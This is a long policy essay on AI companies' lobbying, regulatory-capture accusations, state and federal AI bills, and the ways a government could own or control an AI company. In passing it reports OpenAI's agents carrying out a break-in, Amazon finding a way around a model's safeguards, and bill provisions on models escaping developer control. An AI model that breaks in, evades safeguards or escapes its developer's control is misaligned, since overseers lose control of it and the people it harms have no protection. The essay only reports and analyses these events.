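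OpenAI's requests changed again in 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was backing Illinois SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed an opposing bill. On 29 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, Altman said he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that by 10 September the company was asking Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and mandatory evaluations before a model's release. OpenAI also endorsed the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure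 that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The September request closely resembles the 2023 licence proposal. It could entrench OpenAI if reviews were slow and the rule covered companies some way behind the frontier. OpenAI asked for rules based on capability, which would exempt weak models regardless of training cost but cover capable models from companies behind the leaders. OpenAI may also prefer one federal law because it faces lawsuits and angry state legislatures, and the FRONTIER Act would displace much of what the states have passed.

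In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled and, citing national security, suggested that the United States and its allies consider banning Chinese-made models. The security worry may be genuine, but a ban would also remove some of the cheap open-weight models that limit what OpenAI can charge.

### Positions on the state laws

California's SB 1047 gave leading developers a good opportunity to support strict rules, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI argued in a letter in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the matter. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any of its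 provisions. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders, supported the bill. The entrenchment theory would have predicted that the leaders would support the bill and that a company trying to catch up would oppose it.

Anthropic took a middle position on California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and most penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

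Dario Amodei described his own part in the AI bill in a long post on 7 December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large developer was neutral or supportive, because the others hated the bill far more than they hated ordinary legislation. He wrote several alternative designs, drafted most of the letter requesting amendments and called the governor.

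This episode is stronger evidence for the charge that companies weaken rules than for the charge that they use rules against competitors. Anthropic's changes reduced the duties of every developer the bill covered. The changes may also have been necessary to get any bill to the governor's desk, in which case an honest supporter of regulation would have asked for much the same.

The companies fought less over SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to count a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and a new competitor might not, so the change would have given OpenAI a small advantage. Few small developers would have been affected, though, because the law exempts most of them from its main duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

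Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence of its motives. In June 2025 Amodei had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and asked for a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily. A company would support a law requiring disclosure whether it sincerely believed in disclosure or just wanted credit for what it already did.

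New York's RAISE Act is a slightly better test of the regulatory capture argument. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, objected that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it did not apply to small companies. Clark may have misread the bill or used start-ups as a convenient argument, but a company trying to burden start-ups would have had no reason to raise the point. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the milder version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December.

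### The Sacks dispute

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

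Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Amodei's second point is a good answer on SB 53. His first is incomplete, because most start-ups that buy Anthropic's models will never compete with the company. Anthropic could want these customers to flourish and still want fewer rival developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) counts accusations of regulatory capture among the costs of supporting regulation, which is true but doesn't settle whether the accusations are fair.

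Sacks was right that Anthropic works hard for state laws. In the December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that after SB 53 the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key part in the Illinois law. One critic of the post asked why the head of a private company should be designing American law, and others suspected he wanted to suppress open-weight models.

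But Anthropic played only a small part in the frenzy of state AI legislation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, on its policy site a16z, counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year. It argues that a patchwork of state laws costs start-ups more than large companies. That is plausible for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to thousands of small businesses, but much less plausible for frontier AI laws with a $500 million revenue threshold.

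Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a more precise objection in 2025. According to Reason, he said the leading state proposals included audits, liability and sometimes criminal penalties, so the real alternative was a federal law limited to transparency. On that view, Anthropic's mild proposals helped open the way for harsher ones. This counts against Anthropic only if the harsher rules are not worth having.

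### Lobbying and election money

Federal lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend and which bills they discuss, but not what they ask for. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to about $3 million over the same years. These amounts are tiny for both companies. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. Meta, which has many interests in Washington besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

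Election spending is larger and is better evidence of the donors' aims. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, started with commitments of more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees, which support state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes this as a counterweight to Leading the Future.

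Among these three, the money for lighter or more uniform rules exceeds the money for stricter ones by about eight to one, so it is hard to believe that the industry as a whole is spending to get strict regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives his own money, not the company's. But Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that, awkwardly, he helps to fund a campaign to override state laws while OpenAI's chief strategist promotes a state-by-state approach called "reverse federalism". Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Companies whose products depend on officials' goodwill have reasons to donate that are unrelated to any particular rule.

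Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret, because a company would make it if it feared catastrophe, but also if it expected strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. The details of the laws Anthropic then supports are better evidence of its motive than the amount it gave.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. The draft alarmed many people who usually side with the company.

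Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds match those California already uses, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* also reports them in a House draft, where they help define the risks that large developers must plan for.

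The procedure for stopping a model was new. Only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

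Suppose officials learn that a newly released open-weight model can help people make a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act would let them suspend it that day and defend the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a judge first. If that took a week, thousands of people might have downloaded the weights, and the order would come too late to do much good.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer would prefer an evaluator that needs two weeks to one that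 needs six. The department could not correct this, because the draft did not let it set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including the main frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety and civil rights. Hashim reports that it went further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Because the draft excluded the states and the department could not tighten its rules, only Congress could strengthen the system.

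Bullock had applied a similar standard to other people's bills. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), published in July, he called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state law. Hashim also gave Anthropic some credit for good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

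Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim likewise saw the proposal as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. The fear was reasonable after the takedown of Anthropic's models in June, and someone with no stake in the company might also want a judge to check the power to take models down. But few such people would have required the judge to weigh the developer's losses and also let the developer choose a self-certified auditor.

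### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published framework into legal language because congressional offices had asked for that, and that it left out some of what the company wanted. He admitted that the wording on state law needed work and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

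He defended the court's role, comparing it to emergency procedures for dangerous workplaces and chemicals, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm threshold came from California law and might now be due for review. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with a ban on suspension by any other official, unless the ban covers only some kinds of order. The ban's scope matters because the government used export controls against Anthropic in June.

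Mowshowitz found the comparison with workplaces unconvincing. He argued that courts can weigh ordinary dangers against ordinary benefits, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to suspend the model first and argue afterwards. He added that the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He agreed that officials could abuse the power to suspend models and wanted a quick appeal to a court. His disagreement with Anthropic is therefore mainly about whether the model stays available while the court decides.

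Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) published a different set of proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles for future legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quote the details.

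| Issue | Draft leaked in October | Amodei's essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State safety laws | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Free to go further than federal law in most areas |

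The essay answers most of the October criticism. It may reflect what Amodei had wanted all along, since he had already called for a slower pace in September and Cimino said those ideas were too new to include in the draft. Anthropic may also have been adapting to events. Democrats won control of Congress between the leak and the essay, which made a weak federal law less likely whatever Anthropic asked for.

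In the December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had made the text look like a complete bill and had written the preemption clause too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text and said the team had gone beyond its task. He said the draft was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a serious attempt he would have read every word twice. Bullock, whose criticism had prompted the post, said that Anthropic's leaders had always talked sensibly about safety legislation and that people should now judge the company by its actions. The draft counts as one of those actions whether or not Amodei read it, because congressional offices requested it and might have copied it.

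The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to exclude competitors. Cheap audits, fewer state laws and a requirement that officials go through a court before acting against a company's products would help a small developer, which can least afford a suspension, at least as much as a large one. The draft is much better evidence that companies seek weak rules, but it does not amount to capture because nobody has enacted it. An October headline from Newsquawk relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a Senate bill backed by senators from both parties. If the report is right, the company has real influence, but it is unclear from the headline whether it wanted the bill stronger or weaker.

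### The entrenchment claim, firm by firm

OpenAI's record gives the claim limited support. The licence it proposed in 2023, the ban it suggested on Chinese models and its 2026 request for tests before release could all keep rivals out. But its lobbying in Europe, its opposition to SB 1047 and its support for a liability shield reduced, or would have reduced, the burden on developers in general. There is a stronger case that OpenAI sought weak rules for itself, at least until the summer of 2026. Its requests since then have been stricter, and the details it accepts when Congress writes a bill will show how serious it is about them.

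The case against Anthropic is weaker than Sacks suggested. The state laws it supported exempt most small companies from their main duties, and it has spent money opposing the lighter rules that most of its rivals prefer. The leaked draft suggests self-protection, but that was one episode, and the company has publicly moved away from it. The entrenchment claim would be much more credible if the revised bill dropped the exemption that addresses Sacks's later complaint about the bill's compute threshold.

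Anthropic's newest proposal would probably help its competitors. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. A competitor whose models do not advance the frontier would not have to wait, so it would gain time to catch up. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own models. It also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The delay could still reduce Anthropic's sales, so it is some evidence of sincerity even if it adds little safety.

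Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, so critics have very little reason to accuse them of wanting strict rules. Meta had more to lose than most from a duty to control its models, because it was then publishing the weights of its best ones. Andreessen Horowitz speaks for start-ups, but it has invested in many of them and would profit from light rules whether or not those rules were safe.

Of all the rivals, Chinese developers have the best reason to complain. Besides OpenAI's suggested ban, Amodei has asked Congress for three bills meant to restrain China, and Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is consistent with his support for these controls. The controls also hold back the trailing competitors that do most to keep American prices down. Sincere belief and self-interest would lead to the same conduct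 here, so we cannot tell them apart from the record.

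## How a government could take ownership or control of an AI company

AI companies lobby because they make the decisions about their models and the government only sets limits. A government could take over some or all of those decisions, with or without buying the company. In the United States, the strongest methods would need a new law, but officials can already use several weaker ones.

| Method | US legal basis today | Precedent | Main limit |
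|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or seizure | None in general; needs an act of Congress | Railways, 1917; nuclear material, 1946 | The government must pay the market price |
| Tax paid in shares | None; needs an act of Congress | No American one | Constitutional rules on taxes |
| Rescue | None for AI companies; needs money from Congress | AIG, 2008; General Motors, 2009 | The company must need the money |
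| Minority stake or veto share | Grant programmes and reviews of foreign takeovers | Intel and U.S. Steel, 2025 | The company usually has to agree |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act | Ventilators, 2020 | May not cover products a company doesn't make |
| Contracts and security rules | Procurement and export laws | Anthropic, 2026 | The company can give up government work |

### Purchase or seizure by statute

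Congress could transfer a whole company to the state, or only its models and computers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent for a strategic technology by giving the government ownership of the country's fissile material, and private companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. In December 1917, President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. The government ran them until 1920 and paid the owners a rent based on their average earnings in three earlier years.

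The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the property's market value on the day of the taking. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so buying it would cost roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. Threatening the company first should not lower the price, because courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking.

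The government would still owe compensation if it took only the model weights. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case involving the chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Taking over a company temporarily can also be expensive. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Court held that the owner's compensation had to reflect the customers it had lost in the meantime. An AI developer could make a large claim of this kind if its customers can switch models by changing a setting.

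A president who took control of an AI company without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute gave him that power and Congress had earlier declined to provide it. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

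The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property until that part expired in 1953. An older provision, now in the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that a language model is one of these.

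No bill before Congress would seize an AI company outright. The Cairo Review mentions a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to possible nationalisation of artificial superintelligence, but describes it as contingency planning. A frightened Congress could act much faster than the lack of a bill suggests, since it can pass a law in days when both parties want one, but it would still have to fund the takeover.

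### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public acquire half of each large AI company through a tax rather than a purchase. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the equity of any company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies would pay in shares within 90 days of the law's enactment or of reaching the threshold. Those with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. The bill would also stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their legal address offshore.

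The shares would go into a fund run by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate its seven members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have members for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Its legal goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Each year the fund would spend 5 per cent of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing, but it could not bail out AI companies.

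*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. A half share worth $7 trillion implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. Five per cent of the fund is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, which matches the estimate. But paying that much in cash would leave nothing for health care, education or housing.

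The money would also be hard to raise. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the payments to come from the companies' dividends. The fund would own half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. If they paid out 1 per cent of their value, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit.

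OpenAI's $850 billion is about 6 per cent of $14 trillion, so the estimate must depend heavily on companies that are not mainly model developers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out that the bill also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics, which would give the government a half share of much of Amazon's, Nvidia's and Microsoft's business. Axios doubts that such companies could cleanly separate their AI business from the rest. It also notes that the tax would fall partly on pension funds, which hold these shares for the ordinary Americans the bill is meant to help.

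The threshold creates a cliff like the one revenue exemptions create in safety laws, but more severe. A company valued at $10 billion would lose $5 billion of its equity when its sales passed $200 million. Axios reports that the government would also receive half of any later share issue, so a company that wanted to raise $10 billion from investors would have to issue about $20 billion of shares. Challengers would suffer more than Google or Amazon because they depend more on new investment.

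With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs majority shareholder approval. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to train or release a model. The commission would have to influence those decisions through the directors it helped elect, who may learn of a danger late.

The plan is legally attractive because taxes do not normally require compensation. However, the Constitution requires direct taxes, such as a tax on owning land, to raise the same amount per head in every state, which would be unworkable for shares in AI companies. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, and excise taxes are exempt from that rule. A court might reject that label, or might treat the loss of half a company as a seizure that requires compensation. The nearest foreign precedent is a plan proposed in the 1970s by the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner, under which companies would issue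 shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984, which taxed companies and bought shares with the money, and abolished it in the early 1990s.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and like the other federal bills it will lapse in January 2027.

### Rescue of a failing company

A company that is about to collapse has little power to refuse a new owner. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve used its power to lend in unusual and exigent circumstances to lend it $85 billion in exchange for the right to 79.9 per cent of its equity. Shareholders sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. An appeals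 court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that any claim belonged to AIG itself. By then the government had sold its shares and reported a profit of about $23 billion on the whole rescue.

Officials could not simply repeat this for an AI developer, because in 2010 Congress limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programmes open to many firms. A rescue would need money from Congress, which makes General Motors the better model. The Treasury put about $50 billion from an existing rescue fund into the carmaker, took 61 per cent of the company that emerged from bankruptcy in 2009, and lost more than $10 billion when it sold its shares.

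Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, would use the same opportunity to turn the research operations of OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories and their computing into local or regional utilities. Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development spending, and they see frontier AI as a gap in it. The laboratories would take no advertising money and train only on properly licensed data. Executives and investors would get no special payoff.

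Buying an AI company out of bankruptcy would cost a government much less than seizing it. A bankrupt company can sell its useful assets quickly and drop many of its contracts, leaving suppliers to claim whatever money remains. A public buyer could hire the researchers and acquire the models without taking on most of the future spending that a developer like Anthropic has committed to. But those suppliers include some of the country's largest companies, and they would press Congress to pay them.

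Pay is a harder problem for the plan. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. They concede that private laboratories might still pay far more. If one American developer survived the crash, it could hire the best people from both failed companies. The plan makes most sense if the whole industry collapses, which looks unlikely soon because Anthropic's revenue is still growing quickly. Some readers of the essay also objected that the present administration would use a public AI laboratory for control rather than for the public good.

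### Minority stakes and shares with a veto

The Trump administration has preferred to buy stakes in companies. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. Intel was already due to receive both sums. The government can buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. It has very little say over what Intel does, because it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

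A single share with special veto rights, called a golden share, can give a government more control over a company than a 10% stake. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. administration made its approval conditional on receiving one. The president can use it to block U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters or production abroad and from closing certain plants. The government could set this condition because it reviews foreign takeovers for national security and can refuse to approve them. An AI developer with only American investors doesn't need this approval, but one that sells a large enough stake to a foreign fund might.

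A golden share in an AI developer could cover decisions such as publishing a model's weights or selling the company abroad. For a government worried about safety, a golden share would be more suitable than an Intel-style stake, and it would cost almost nothing. It would also give one official power over the company that is easy to abuse.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI's Sam Altman had first raised a similar idea with officials in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a plan for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing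 Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports a proposed donation of between 1 and 5 per cent of the company.

At OpenAI's June valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that a year, each person would get about $6 annually. That is too little to share the gains from AI widely, though the stake might be enough to make officials protective of OpenAI. Tech Times reports the objection that such stakes would favour the largest companies over smaller ones without government backing, and a company that gives away shares voluntarily may be hoping for that advantage.

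Anthropic was not in talks about a stake, according to Tech Times. Stan notes that no legal mechanism exists for the plan, and AI developers have no large unpaid grants that the government could turn into shares, as it did with Intel. Talks with OpenAI were continuing in July, and no transfer of shares appears to have followed.

### Compulsory orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders that the president considers necessary for national defence, if the company can fulfil them, and to complete them before its other work. The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. Other parts of the Act provide for subsidies and compulsory reports. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

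In March 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made. The company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so nobody tested whether the order was lawful. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's reporting powers to make AI developers disclose safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in 2025.

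The Act would work best for getting access to an existing model or computing power. An order could require a cloud company to serve a military customer ahead of a private one. Using the Act to change how a model behaves would be much harder. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that a version of its model without safeguards is a new product and that its usage policy is part of its terms. The government would reply that the model is the same and that no private company should decide which lawful military uses to allow. Courts have not settled the question.

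*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier lab employee who writes as jhallard, also describes a technical obstacle. Some refusals come from separate filters around a model, which a developer can switch off, but others come from the model's training. Removing those requires more training by people who understand the model, and officials may be unable to specify the result they want precisely enough to enforce it. The Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, so the government cannot use it to keep an unwilling researcher at work.

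Its penalties are also old. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying a priority order is $10,000, and Anthropic earns about that much revenue every five seconds. Prison sentences of up to a year and court orders are more serious threats.

### Contracts, security rules and the Anthropic dispute

A government can also exert control as a customer and through its security rules. It can refuse to buy, withhold a clearance or restrict exports, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Cloud companies can take part too. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards before the restriction.

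A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, showed how far such pressure can go. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

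In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons, for which it considered Claude too unreliable, and on surveillance, where it thought the law had not caught up with AI, but gave up most of the others. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

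Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. The department then issued the supply-chain label under two laws. It did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The courts have so far disagreed about the two labels. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the label based on a military procurement statute. She ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its own model. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

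On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not turn off Claude remotely, but it trained each new version, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's opinions. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

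Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive acts such as sabotage, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

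The surviving label does less damage than Hegseth threatened in his announcement. The Justice Department conceded in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic had warned of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, and it has not dropped the two restrictions.

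The department did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic either, but it could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Competition therefore reduced the pressure on both sides. If there had been only one licensed developer, the department could not have switched and would have had a much stronger reason to compel that developer to comply. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

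### What the state would acquire

An AI company owns little that keeps its value without continual work. If a government seized the best model today and froze it, a free model might match its general ability by the spring, judging by how far open-weight models have lagged recently. The weights could still be valuable for a specific military task, where reliability may matter more than having the newest model. But they would quickly lose value for hacking, where small advantages matter a lot.

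Much of the computing power that AI companies use belongs to other companies. A government that took over Anthropic would get its contracts with cloud companies and chip suppliers, and would have to pay what they require, but it would not get most of the data centres. Google DeepMind's parent company, by contrast, owns data centres and designs its own chips, but these also run Google's search engine and other products, so a government would struggle to separate DeepMind's share.

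Staff would be the hardest asset to keep. Most non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to leave without another job. Some joined for reasons other than money, and a forced change in the company's purpose could remove those reasons. jhallard thinks that a few individuals can make the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one, and that much of what they know is not written down. Meta's expensive hiring from its rivals did not enable it to catch up with them, so rebuilding a team with public money could fail too.

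His essay describes an imaginary government takeover of Anthropic. The government compels the company to remove some safeguards, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave, and the teams they led have to reorganise. Investors then value the company less because the state might interfere again, so the company cannot raise the money for its computing contracts. The government guarantees those contracts and demands board seats and more classified work in return. Customers move to faster competitors, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

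The story is a thought experiment, and each step could turn out differently. A government could pay researchers well, leave them alone and keep only a veto over releases. Departures would do less harm if the state took over every American developer, since researchers would have to move abroad or leave the field to avoid working for it. Some researchers would welcome a job at a public laboratory, just as OpenAI's founders once accepted lower pay to work at a non-profit one.

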